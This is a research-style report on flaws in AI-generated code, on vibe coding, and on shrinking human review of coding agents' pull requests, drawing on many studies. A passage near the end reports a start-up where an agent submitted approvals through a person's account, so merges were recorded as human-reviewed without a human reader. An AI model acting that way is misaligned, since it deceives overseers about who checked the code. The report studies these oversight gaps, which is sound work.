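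### AI-written code on GitHub

Trials end when participants hand in their code, but real code can go through further checks. To find out which flaws remain, researchers look at AI-written code in public projects. Fu and colleagues collected snippets that developers had made with Copilot and two similar tools, and a scanner found weaknesses in 29.5 per cent of the Python snippets and 24.2 per cent of the JavaScript ones. Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files attributed to AI tools. *Securing AI-Generated Code* reports that 12.1 per cent had at least one detectable weakness, but it is unclear whether that figure covers all the files or only the Python ones.

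These figures are at least a quarter lower than the 40 per cent from the Copilot test, but the difference may come from the tasks rather than from developers removing flaws. The Copilot test used tasks chosen for their security risk, while the code on GitHub does whatever its developers needed. Neither GitHub study can show what developers rejected. Both also depend on some visible sign that AI wrote the code, and developers who label it may be more or less careful than those who do not.

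*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tried to identify unlabelled AI code by its style, both in changes to the top 1,000 GitHub projects from 2022 to 2025 and in more than 7,000 changes linked to known vulnerabilities. AI code was common in tests, documentation and the routine code that connects other parts, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings. Some flaws in AI code were nearly identical across unrelated projects, which suggests that they came from a shared model.

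The same researchers found that AI-introduced defects persisted longer and spread to more files where review was shallow. This is the most direct evidence from real projects that human review matters. It does not prove that closer review would have removed the flaws, because projects with shallow review may also have fewer people to fix defects. The analysis also depends on how well the detector identifies AI-written code, and heavily edited code is hard to classify as AI-written or human-written.

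### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

A flaw in a public project may never matter if nobody can exploit it. Published advisories, which warn users of vulnerabilities, cover flaws that someone considered worth fixing. *Vibe Security Radar*, run by the Georgia Tech research group SSLab, lists advisories for flaws that AI-written code introduced. One entry concerns a program called MyTube, in which a visitor could gain administrator rights without logging in.

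The group starts with a security advisory and looks for the commit that fixed the flaw. It then searches the project's history for the earlier commit that added the faulty lines, and checks whether that commit carries the signature of one of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. Finally, a language model reads both commits and judges whether the earlier one caused the vulnerability.

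The group's latest count covers May 2025 to 24 March 2026. It scanned 46,831 advisories and found 78 such cases, 43 of them critical or high in severity. News reports in the spring gave 74 cases, and Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* put the number of advisories at over 43,000. *Vibe Coding*, an article in the Italian magazine Panorama, reported that the list still showed 78 cases after mid-July.

The 78 cases are 0.17 per cent of the 46,831 advisories, which probably understates the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. The group could trace a fix for only 24 per cent of the advisories, or about 11,200. Many AI tools leave no signature, and developers can delete the signatures that others leave. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* quotes Hanqing Zhao, a researcher in the group, on OpenClaw, a project that has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely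 AI-written. The group could confirm only about 20 of its cases. Based on projects like this one, Zhao estimates that the real number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 750. Vibe Security Radar acknowledges that the language model may also wrongly attribute a flaw to an AI commit, though such errors would have to be very common to outweigh the missing cases.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise could have come from AI code becoming more dangerous, from developers accepting more of it, or from more tools beginning to sign their commits.

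Turning the count into a rate requires dividing it by the amount of AI-written code that could have produced an advisory. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) offers a possible starting point. It counted about 1.13 million commits by GitHub Copilot's agent, 850,000 by Claude Code and 210,000 by Google's Jules. Dividing 78 by the total of 2.2 million gives about one vulnerability for every 28,000 commits. This rate is almost meaningless because the commits are undercounted, the two projects did not cover the same tools or period, and most commits go into programs that nobody inspects for vulnerabilities. A fair comparison would also need the rate for human commits in similar projects.

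The same researchers checked how often a later human bug fix changed lines that an AI commit had touched, and found that this happened less often than expected by chance. They suspect that developers give agents mostly bug fixes and maintenance, which would make the result a poor guide to the quality of AI code on harder work. The result also covers bugs in general, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

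### How many flaws do developers remove?

All these measurements describe either the code before a person saw it or the code afterwards. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

flaws in accepted code = flaws in raw output − flaws the developer removes + flaws the developer adds

Researchers who study code on GitHub can count only the flaws that remain after review, so they cannot separate the developer's care from the assistant's quality. Suppose an assistant writes 100 functions and 40 contain a flaw. If the developer repairs 20 and introduces five new flaws, 25 remain, the same number as if the assistant had produced 25 flaws and the developer had accepted everything unread.

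Sandoval and colleagues came closest to measuring both sides. They logged which suggestions the students took or rejected, and had the models write 30 complete solutions alone, as if a user had accepted everything that compiled. But checking solutions for security by hand took so long that they covered only five of the 30, all from the weakest of the three available models. Perry and colleagues measured how much each answer differed from the nearest AI output. They report that 87 per cent of the secure answers required significant edits, which suggests that people had to contribute a good deal themselves. But a secure answer written without any AI code would also count as heavily edited, so the figure does not show how many flawed suggestions people repaired.

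In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) observed 14 professional developers as they worked with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each chose a task, such as adding a page where users edit their profile, and none of the instructions mentioned security. Two of the 14 caught a security problem without being prompted. One saw that the profile page took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another user's profile by changing the ID number in the request. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it added protection that he had not thought of.

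The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that had unaddressed flaws, even though the researchers had just interviewed them about security and some had named the relevant dangers. One said he would not have accepted the result in his job, so a real project might have gone better. Bappy and colleagues did not list how many problems each program contained, so the two-in-14 figure counts people and the share of flaws missed is unknown. They also describe the first prompts inconsistently, writing in one place that nobody mentioned security and in another that 12 of the 14 did not.

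Researchers can avoid that uncertainty by planting the flaws themselves, as Oh and colleagues did when they gave developers deliberately insecure suggestions. In a similar experiment described by Bappy and colleagues, Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's answers to contain insecure code. Developers frequently trusted this code, including an outdated method of protecting passwords, and did not check it properly. Fewer used it when reminded about security. Such experiments can measure how often people catch a given kind of mistake, but not how often they encounter it in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the flaws.

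Developers can also remind the assistant about security. Mousavi and colleagues reopened their participants' old Copilot sessions and asked it to improve the code according to security best practices. It fixed 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings and the one trust manager that accepted every certificate, but only 42 per cent of the missing server-name checks. For the OAuth task, it gave advice on storing keys but ignored the other flaws. *Broken by Default* reports that models identified 70 of 89 pieces of their own vulnerable code when asked to review it. Every piece was vulnerable, so a model that called all code unsafe would have scored 89, and the test could not measure false alarms.

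Developers would improve their chances of catching security flaws by asking the AI about security, but few in these studies did. In Mousavi and colleagues' trial, only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot, although all had been told that it counted. One of the two asked for a security review, read the recommendations and handed in the code without acting on them.

There is still no general estimate of how often developers remove security flaws from AI-generated code. The trials support only the claims that people often accept insecure code when it works, and that they do better when they know what to look for. None of them followed flawed suggestions from a current model through acceptance and later review to see how many survived. Evidence is most lacking for coding agents, where a developer may receive hundreds of changed lines at once and a colleague reviewing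 the pull request could still catch what the developer missed.

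## What is vibe coding, and who works that way?

Some developers accept hundreds of changed lines from a coding agent without reading any of them, and only check whether the program works. People have called this vibe coding since February 2025. Estimates of how common it is vary widely, partly because researchers define the term differently.

### Karpathy's post

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, introduced the term "vibe coding" in a post on X, which Willison (2025) quotes in full in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. Karpathy described speaking his requests to the agent in Cursor, including trivial ones such as halving the empty space in a sidebar, which he was too lazy to find in the code. "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. When the program reported an error, he pasted the message back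 without comment, which usually fixed it. If the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could readily understand, which he thought "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

Each of these habits removes a chance to learn what the code does. Someone who pastes an error message back to the AI never finds out what caused the error, whereas participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment said they later knew where to look for bugs because of mistakes they had made themselves. Karpathy could do without that knowledge because he was an expert programmer, could throw the project away, and could start reading the code whenever he wanted.

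### How the meaning widened

The term spread within weeks, and newspapers including the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* wrote about it. By 19 March, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, was complaining that people used it for any code written with an AI's help. He defined vibe coding as building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. If a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else, Willison calls the work software development, even if the model wrote every line. His own rule for serious projects was never to commit code he could not explain.

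About six weeks later, Willison published a post accusing two publishers and three authors of misunderstanding the term. Reece (2025), another blogger, quotes Willison's definition at the time: "generating code with AI without caring about the code that is produced". This differs slightly from his earlier definition. A shop owner who cannot read code may care a great deal whether it is safe but be unable to review it.

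Willison also looked for a name for the careful way of working. In *Vibe engineering*, he wrote that he had tried to establish "AI-assisted programming" with "approximately zero success", and he proposed "vibe engineering" as the opposite of vibe coding. He later settled on "agentic engineering".

The disagreement over what vibe coding means affects the statistics. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey described it as generating entire applications from prompts, which doesn't specify whether anyone reads the code. Suppose the shop's developer has an agent write a complete stock-keeping program and reads every line before using it. She is vibe coding by Stack Overflow's description but not by Willison's. The reverse is true if she accepts a change to the shop's existing software without reading it.

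Evidence that AI wrote code can also be mistaken for evidence that nobody read it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) illustrates the spread of vibe coding with a report that a quarter of the start-ups in one 2025 intake of Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, had code written almost entirely by AI. That figure doesn't measure how much of the code the start-ups reviewed.

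### What people do on camera

For *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) searched YouTube and Twitch, a live-streaming site, in March and early April 2025 and found 35 videos of people who said they were vibe coding. They kept the five that showed most of a realistic project with little editing and in which the programmer talked through their thinking. These videos last about eight and a half hours in total and cover four projects: an animated diagram, new features for a gaming website, a program for asking questions about a code base, and a service to help international students apply for jobs.

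The programmers repeatedly chose a small goal, prompted the model, looked at the result, accepted or rejected it, and tried out the program. If something was wrong, they refined the prompt or fixed the code by hand. They skimmed diffs rather than reading them line by line, and judged the size of a change by the amount of green (added lines) and red (deleted lines). They checked whether the code called the right function and read the model's comments, slowing down only when something caught their eye. One accepted a large number of changes within two seconds.

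Sarkar and Drosos attribute this speed to expertise. The programmers knew what such code usually looks like and how their own project fitted together, so they could spot a wrong name or a needlessly complicated solution at a glance. One opened the browser's error console as soon as a page came up blank, and another guessed the cause of a fault from the error message. This kind of scanning works for flaws that look odd, but a missing time limit on a password-reset token doesn't show up as anything odd on the screen.

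Accepting a result that is nearly right can cause trouble later. In one of the videos outside the final five, a programmer building an exchange-rate program asked for historical rates. The model produced a page that looked up a single date, and the programmer accepted it despite wanting a range. When the programmer later asked explicitly for a range elsewhere in the program, the new code still fetched one date. The programmer blamed the earlier choice, which had become the pattern for later code.

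None of the four worked entirely as Karpathy described. The maker of the diagram came closest, accepting code after little inspection and refusing to fix an error by hand because that would break with Karpathy's approach. The owner of the gaming website had 150,000 lines of code to protect and intended to review even a page listing membership benefits. When the owner did so on the live stream, a viewer objected that "code review is not vibe coding". The student service's developer said people should not follow the AI blindly. By Willison's definition, much of this work was not vibe coding.

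Four projects are too few to establish what is usual, and these programmers were performing for an audience. That may have made them hastier, as when one decided to "just wing it" instead of testing a function, but it may also have made them more careful. Sarkar and Drosos chose videos with plenty of spoken reflection, which probably favoured thoughtful programmers. All four could program, so the videos provide no evidence about people who cannot.

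### What people write about it

Fawzy and colleagues covered a wider range of people by collecting blogs, forum posts and news articles about vibe coding. They found 154 sources by searching Google and following links in the sources, and kept 101 after checking each for relevance and quality. From these they took 518 passages, each describing one behaviour or opinion, and sorted them into themes. In 132 of the passages, the subject was how people checked the code.

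| What the passage described | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping tests and review, and relying on the program to run | 48 | 36% |
| Testing or editing the code by hand | 38 | 29% |
| Trusting the code without checking it | 24 | 18% |
| Having the AI check its own work | 13 | 10% |
| Pasting errors back instead of finding their cause | 6 | 5% |
| Running the code and taking success as proof | 2 | 2% |
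| Failing to check because of confusion or complexity | 1 | 1% |

In 85 of the 132 passages (64 per cent), people skipped checks, trusted the code or left the checking to the AI. Fawzy and colleagues warn that such shares do not measure how common a behaviour is among vibe coders. One reason is that they looked for accounts of people who used AI code with few changes or little testing, and excluded accounts of experienced developers who supervised the AI carefully and skipped no checks. This selection made a high share of skipped checks almost certain.

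The number of passages also doesn't show how many people work each way, because one article could supply several passages and some describe no particular event. For example, Fawzy and colleagues counted a general remark that businesses often trust AI code uncritically as a case of uncritical trust. The categories overlap, since someone who only runs the program to see whether it works could belong in the first row or the sixth. One researcher did most of the sorting, and a colleague checked part of it.

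The review is better evidence of why people accept unread code. Of the 140 passages about motives, 87 were about speed and 20 were about being able to build software without training. People also seemed to know the code had flaws. Of 114 passages about quality, 78 described the code as fast but flawed, and only three called it clean. Choosing speed despite known flaws can be sensible for a program that nobody else depends on, though Fawzy and colleagues call it a paradox.

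### Do professionals work this way?

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) titled their study of experienced developers *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience use coding agents for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers chose, and then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 experienced developers.

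Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Huang and colleagues say all nine were working in areas they knew, although the paper classifies one of the nine inconsistently. Another developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the program. The remaining three were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code. They set requirements, watched what the agent did and tried out the program. Two of them rejected extra packages the agent proposed installing.

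Huang and colleagues count all 13 developers as being in control. That is fair if control means steering the agent, but by Willison's definition the three who did not read the code were close to vibe coding. One of them, who was building a login system, reviewed the plan, never let the agent carry out more than six steps at once, and checked the result by using the pages. Login pages can work perfectly and still have a security flaw. In this small group, people were least likely to read the code when they knew least about the subject.

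The survey respondents also said they supervised agents a good deal. On average, they reported having to change the agent's code about half the time. None thought agents were suitable for working entirely on their own. Twenty-three said agents could not produce finished code in one attempt without changes or checking, while five said they could. However, one respondent said a prototype of about 2,000 lines "can even be vibe coded efficiently".

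Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 people who had been active on GitHub projects related to AI, and 6 per cent responded. They acknowledge that this sampling favoured people who like AI. If even enthusiasts say they supervise their agents, developers who distrust AI probably do too. But the respondents described their own habits, and the 13 observed developers knew that researchers were watching. In Acar and colleagues' study, participants said they had been more careful than they were.

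Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports on a far larger survey, in which nearly 72 per cent of respondents said vibe coding was not part of their professional work and another 5 per cent rejected it emphatically. That leaves at most 23 per cent who might have done it at work. Given how Stack Overflow described the term, developers could truthfully have answered no even if they accepted unread changes to an existing program every day or built whole applications at weekends without reading the code.

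The answers also date from before agents became common at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of respondents used agents at work daily in April 2026, compared with 14 per cent in the 2025 survey. The April figure comes from a smaller poll that included executives and architects, so the rise among developers may differ. A person who uses an agent every day may still read everything it writes.

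The company's next annual survey appeared in October 2026. Libnanews' *Developers* reports 30,903 valid responses, mostly from people recruited through Stack Overflow's site, blog and mailing list, so they are volunteers rather than a random sample. Almost half said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and 6.6 per cent trusted it for important decisions. These answers describe attitudes, and someone who trusts only what they can verify may still skip the verification when busy.

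Another survey suggests that many developers still read the code. JetBrains surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report, and 58 per cent said they had to spend more time reviewing AI-generated code or other output, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report. They could still be spending less time on each line, because agents produce so much more code.

Willison's habits have changed since he drew his line. In May 2026 he wrote of coding agents, "I'm not reviewing every line of code that they write anymore", even for software in real use (Willison, 2026, *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*). He was confident that Claude Code would correctly write a routine function that runs an SQL query and returns the result. He still has it add automated tests, and many professional projects now rely on tests instead of reading the code. The change in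 his habits upset him. He noted that each time the model gets something right without supervision, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

He is one programmer, but he had thought harder than most about where vibe coding begins, and he started doing it without deciding to. He gradually stopped reading the code as the agents became more reliable. A survey that asks developers whether they vibe code would probably miss this kind of change.

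### People who cannot read the code

All these professionals can choose to read the code. Vibe coding has also brought in people who cannot program at all. They may see and accept the same diff as the shop's developer, but they cannot review it. Willison's definition covers both groups, although advice to read more carefully helps only the professionals.

Fawzy and colleagues cite research on people with little or no programming training. Feldman and Anderson (2024) found that people without formal training could produce basic programs with AI, but struggled to express what they wanted and to verify whether the code was correct. In a study by Zi and colleagues, students in a first programming course succeeded on only 32.5 per cent of tasks that tested their comprehension of AI-generated code. People who have never taken such a course would presumably do worse.

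Someone in this position can check how the program behaves. A 2025 preprint of a review by Fawzy and colleagues cites practitioners who have documented vibe-coded applications with no authentication, no authorisation, or secrets written into the code. Each of these flaws can expose users' data while the application appears to work.

The owner of a small shop, who cannot program, might ask an agent for a page where customers can track their orders. The page needs authentication, which checks who a visitor is, or anyone who has its web address can open it. It also needs authorisation, which checks what that visitor may see. Without this second check, a customer looking at order 1041 can change the number in the web address to 1042 and read a stranger's name and address. A professional in Bappy and colleagues' study noticed a similar fault in a profile page by looking at how the code identified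 the user.

The third flaw is harder to see from outside. If the agent puts the database password into code that runs in the customer's browser, anybody can view that code, copy the password and read the database directly. The owner logs in, sees her own test order and concludes that everything works.

She could discover the missing authorisation without reading any code by creating a second customer account and trying to open the first customer's order. But she would need to know that this kind of fault exists. She could also ask the AI to look for security problems, but few people do, even among professionals who know the dangers.

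In a software company, a colleague might catch these faults when reviewing the pull request. Fawzy and colleagues report that analysts and policy staff have built automations and public-facing forms without involving their IT departments, so there may be no one else to review the code. Some of these builders cannot repair what breaks. The 2025 preprint calls them a new class of vulnerable developers, who can build a product but cannot find its faults. In 14 of the 132 passages about people's experiences, a project broke down or its maker gave up on it.

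### The case for not reading

The strongest argument for vibe coding is that many of its products would not otherwise exist. Willison argues that everyone should be able to automate tedious tasks without a computer science degree, and that some people who start this way will become good programmers. Without vibe coding, people without that training may use a spreadsheet, keep doing the chore by hand or do nothing, rather than get code that a professional has reviewed.

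Reading the code also has little value when the maker can see any failure and is the only person it would hurt. In the diagram from Sarkar and Drosos's study, for example, the programmer can see if an arrow points to the wrong box, and nobody loses money or private information. Experienced programmers also learn from such experiments. By March 2025, Willison had published more than 80 programs made this way, which he said had taught him what the models could and could not do.

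He advised beginners to limit vibe coding to projects where a bug could do little harm, to be careful with passwords and private data, and to ask someone more experienced before sharing a program with others. He also told them to avoid services that charge by use without a spending limit, since he had heard of people running up bills of thousands of dollars.

Some of the protection can come from where the code runs. Willison praised Claude Artifacts, a feature of Anthropic's chat tool. As he described it in March 2025, it ran programs inside a restricted frame on a web page, where they could use only approved libraries and could not make network requests. A faulty program could still give a wrong answer, but it could not send the user's data elsewhere, even if the user could not read the code. The restrictions also ruled out most useful connections to other services.

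A project's stakes can rise without anyone deciding to raise them. Sarkar and Drosos observed that vibe coding blurs the boundary between a prototype and a finished product, because a working program exists almost from the start. The developer of the job-application service said it did not need to be ready for real use, yet had already planned user accounts, payments and ways to make money from it. In May 2026 Willison still thought vibe coding fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its maker, but "grossly irresponsible" for software that handles other people's information. An experienced programmer will usually notice when a project moves from the first kind to the second, but someone who cannot read the code may add a contact form to a hobby website without realising that the site now stores strangers' personal details.

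## What happens to human review when agents write whole changes?

Code for a hobby website rarely gets a second reader, but in a company or a larger open-source project, a colleague may still catch what the developer missed or never read. This review matters more when an agent wrote the code. It is also harder to provide, because each developer can now open far more pull requests while reviewers have no more time than before.

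### One company's "2x mandate"

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports on a company before and after it introduced a "2x mandate", whose name suggests a target of doubling output. At the company's April 2026 level of AI use, each developer opened about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

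Suppose a team used to open 100 pull requests a month, of which people reviewed 89 and skipped 11. At 1.8 times the volume, it opens 180, and people review about 122 and skip about 58. People review over a third more changes, but the number they skip is about five times as large. This assumes that the volume and review-rate figures describe the same period. The median reviewer still commented in only about three reviews a month, so the extra reviews probably either were approvals without comment or came from additional reviewers.

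The share of pull requests that were merged stayed about the same, so the extra changes reached the product instead of piling up in a queue. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, grew 1.4-fold per developer, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Reverts therefore fell by about a fifth as a share of the total.

These figures make it unlikely that the mandate led to a flood of changes that visibly broke the product. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of review. The merge rate stays high if reviewers approve everything without reading it, and a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to one pull request and decides to undo it. If the shop's password-reset function has no time limit on its tokens, nothing breaks and nobody reverts it. Agents may also make reverts rarer regardless of quality, because a team that can get a fix from an agent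 in minutes has less reason to undo the whole change. The researchers call merge and revert rates "coarse quality proxies".

They also compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-authored ones received about 9 per cent more human comments and took 22 per cent longer from start to finish. They were no less likely to be reviewed by a human and went through no more rounds of review. Human review therefore seems to have declined for hand-written changes too. However, a comparison within each developer's work cannot show whether the heaviest AI users now get less review on everything they submit.

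### Which developers go unreviewed

Data from many organisations suggest that some developers get less review on everything. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, which merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. The researchers counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author had filed a formal review. They found traces of AI authorship in no pull requests in early 2024 and in 17 per cent by the end of the study.

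Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically reviewed less often than the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. When the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, the gap disappeared. In an invented example of how that can happen, developer A gets 30 per cent of her pull requests reviewed and developer B gets 80 per cent, whether or not AI wrote the code. A opens 90 with AI and 10 without, and B opens 10 with AI and 90 without. Counted together, 35 of the 100 AI pull requests get a review, compared with 75 of the 100 others. If each developer counts equally, the rate is 55 per cent for both kinds. The pooled figures differ only because A, whose pull requests are reviewed less often, uses AI more.

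The researchers call one group "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. In early 2024, other people reviewed about half of this group's pull requests. That share later fell below 30 per cent overall, but only to about 40 per cent in projects that were active throughout. Part of the drop therefore came from newer projects, where reviews were rarer.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code on every type of pull request. The rate for pull requests without traces of AI fell to about the level of the AI ones. The researchers treat this as a sign of reduced attention, which is plausible, but the rate would also fall if changes contained more routine code that needs no comment.

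### Merged within six minutes

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) uses a public collection of GitHub pull requests by five coding agents. The curated part of the collection contains 33,596 pull requests from late December 2024 to July 2025, in 2,807 public projects that more than 100 GitHub users had starred (roughly, bookmarked). Of the pull requests that were merged, 57.7 per cent were merged within six minutes of opening. The share was 80 per cent among those merged without any review or comment. Merged pull requests with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

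Six minutes is very little time to understand a change across half a dozen files, but it is counted from when the pull request opens, and a developer may have read the code before then. Three of the five agents (OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) open pull requests through the account of the developer who started the agent. The shop's developer could spend an hour going through the reset function in her editor, open the pull request and merge it a minute later. GitHub would record the same short merge time for someone who had never looked at the code.

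*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) found that the developer who merged an agent's pull request was usually the one who had given the agent the task. The study covered 9,427 agent pull requests that had closed by August 2025, of which projects accepted 6,819. The same developer had assigned the task and merged the result in 6,337 of those, or 93 per cent. Only 1,501 of the accepted pull requests had any review comments.

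Cynthia and colleagues also report that developers accepted about three quarters of the agents' changes without modifying them, but their counts conflict, so the share merged unmodified is uncertain. One table lists 1,653 modified pull requests among the 6,819, while their description of the method gives 4,339, which would leave only 36 per cent unmodified.

Developers who knew a project less well were also less careful when merging their agents' code. Cynthia and colleagues ranked developers by how many of a project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and called the top fifth core developers. Core developers merged 11.2 per cent of their agents' pull requests without running any automated checks, compared with 19.1 per cent for other developers.

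*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0 per cent of merged pull requests that a person had produced together with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true for changes that people wrote alone. The difference might arise because contributors who owned little code used AI for smaller and safer tasks, a possibility the researchers leave to later work.

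### The share without any review

Developers seem to have become less willing to merge agents' work without review. Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,000 public projects that had received pull requests from both agents and humans, and collected the full history of the 2,860 they could still find. In mid-2025, over 50 per cent of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12 per cent, slightly below the share for humans' pull requests, which had stayed at about 14 per cent. Over the same period, the share of projects that merged every agent pull request without review fell from 34 to 13 per cent.

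In the projects that skipped reviews, developers merged agents' changes without review at rates that depended on the type of change: 69 per cent for changes to tests, 41 per cent for changes that reorganised code, and 25 per cent for bug fixes. The rates for human changes ranged only from 8 to 14 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues infer that these projects decide what to review by perceived risk. That would be sensible, though a developer who relies on tests instead of reading the code needs the tests to be right.

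Agarwal and colleagues define "no human review" narrowly. They count a pull request as reviewed even if only its own author took part in the discussion, and they treat the developer who started an agent as the author of its pull request. The table gives average shares across projects for the whole period. It shows a higher share of unreviewed agent pull requests than the February figure because it includes the early months and weights all projects equally, regardless of size.

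| Who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | Humans' pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The rate of independent review for agents' pull requests is 65.5 per cent (40.1 + 4.6 + 20.8) if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and 25.4 per cent if not. The rate for humans' pull requests is 48.0 per cent.

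Which figure is more useful depends on what the review is for. A developer who reads a diff from an agent she prompted is seeing the code for the first time, so she may notice a mistake that she would overlook in her own code. But a colleague may think of a requirement that she left out of the prompt.

Most of the change since mid-2025 came from developers who began taking part in reviews of their own agents' pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues found only a modest rise in reviews involving someone else. They also mention a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends can be real, because more pull requests can get some review while each reviewer checks less carefully.

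These findings are compatible with the decline in human review at the company with the 2x mandate. That company started with people reviewing nearly nine in ten pull requests, whereas the public projects started with many developers merging agents' work on their own. Agarwal and colleagues' sample also excludes private code and projects that never used agents.

### Do agents' changes merge faster or slower?

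Studies disagree about speed as well. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, agents' pull requests merged faster than humans' in every month. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026 for agents, and from about five hours to eight for humans. *On Autopilot?* also found that pull requests people produced with AI closed faster than pull requests people wrote alone. But at the company with the mandate, AI-authored pull requests took 22 per cent longer.

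Self-merging probably explains much of the difference, because a developer who merges her own agent's pull request doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. At the company, AI-authored changes were as likely as others to need a person's attention, and the number of changes needing that attention was growing. The company study also compared changes by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size, whereas the GitHub figures combine large features and one-line corrections by thousands of different people.

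How long an agent's pull request waits to be closed also depends on the project. In Russo's illustration, project A closes three agent pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and project B closes three after 20, 40 and 80 hours. Waits within each project vary by a factor of four, but a typical wait in B is 20 times as long as in A. A pull request's project therefore predicts its wait far better than the overall average does.

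Russo found that about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open was between projects, even after he allowed for the size and type of the change, the agent, and the project's popularity, language, activity, size and age. He measured the time on a logarithmic scale so that a few waits of several weeks would not dominate. Projects differed more in how long agents' pull requests waited than in how long humans' did. For waits of several hours, the typical wait in a project one standard deviation slower than average was about 2.8 times as long as in an average project for agents, and 2.2 times as long for humans. Written rules can explain little of this, since only 7 of 316 projects had a policy on agents' contributions in force.

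The choice of project doesn't fully explain why agents' pull requests merge faster than humans'. If developers mostly use agents in projects that merge everything quickly, agents will look fast in a pooled average even if every project treats agents and humans alike. But Agarwal and colleagues still found that agents were faster when they took each project's median first. In Russo's comparison within the same projects, 9.6 per cent of the agents' pull requests merged within two minutes without a recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9 per cent of the humans'.

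In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how long a pull request takes to merge from what a maintainer can see when it opens, such as the length of the description and the number of changed lines. These features explained merge time only modestly, which the researchers take as a sign that reviewers' availability and each team's way of working play a major part.

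Averages across agents also depend on which agents are in the sample. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 9,428 agent pull requests from 489 popular Python projects. Projects merged 90 per cent of the pull requests from Codex and 38 per cent of those from Cognition's Devin. Codex accounted for almost two thirds of the pull requests, so any average across all of them mostly reflects Codex.

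Thin review would matter less if agents' changes contained fewer faults. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant. But developers mainly gave agents repetitive, well-structured tasks, which are probably less risky. The result is reassuring about the work agents did in these projects, but it does not show that developers could skip review of harder changes or that they would have noticed a security flaw that causes no visible bug.

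### An approval without a reader

All these studies rely on GitHub's records, which show which account approved a change but not what its owner read. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a fintech start-up in which 71 of 263 merges (27 per cent) rested solely on approvals that an agent had submitted through a person's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by that person. This is one very small company, but its case shows that a recorded approval does not prove that a person read the change.

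GitHub's records can therefore understate or overstate human review. They omit the time a developer spent with the code before opening the pull request, and they may count reviews that no person carried out.

### What developers who use agents say

GitHub does not record whether developers read the code they accept, but researchers can ask them. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of them daily, for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Fifty per cent said that they sometimes accepted an agent's code without fully understanding it because rewriting it would have taken too long. Forty-six per cent worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

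The statement about approval combines an action with a reason, so a developer who approves code without fully understanding it because the tests passed, or because a colleague asked her to hurry, might have disagreed. The share who approve code they do not fully understand could therefore be higher than 50 per cent. But "sometimes" may mean once a month, and Wu and colleagues did not ask the same question about code written by coworkers. Reviewers at Microsoft struggled to understand changes in 2013, and some presumably approved changes they had not fully understood, so part of the 50 per cent may reflect a habit that predates AI-generated code.

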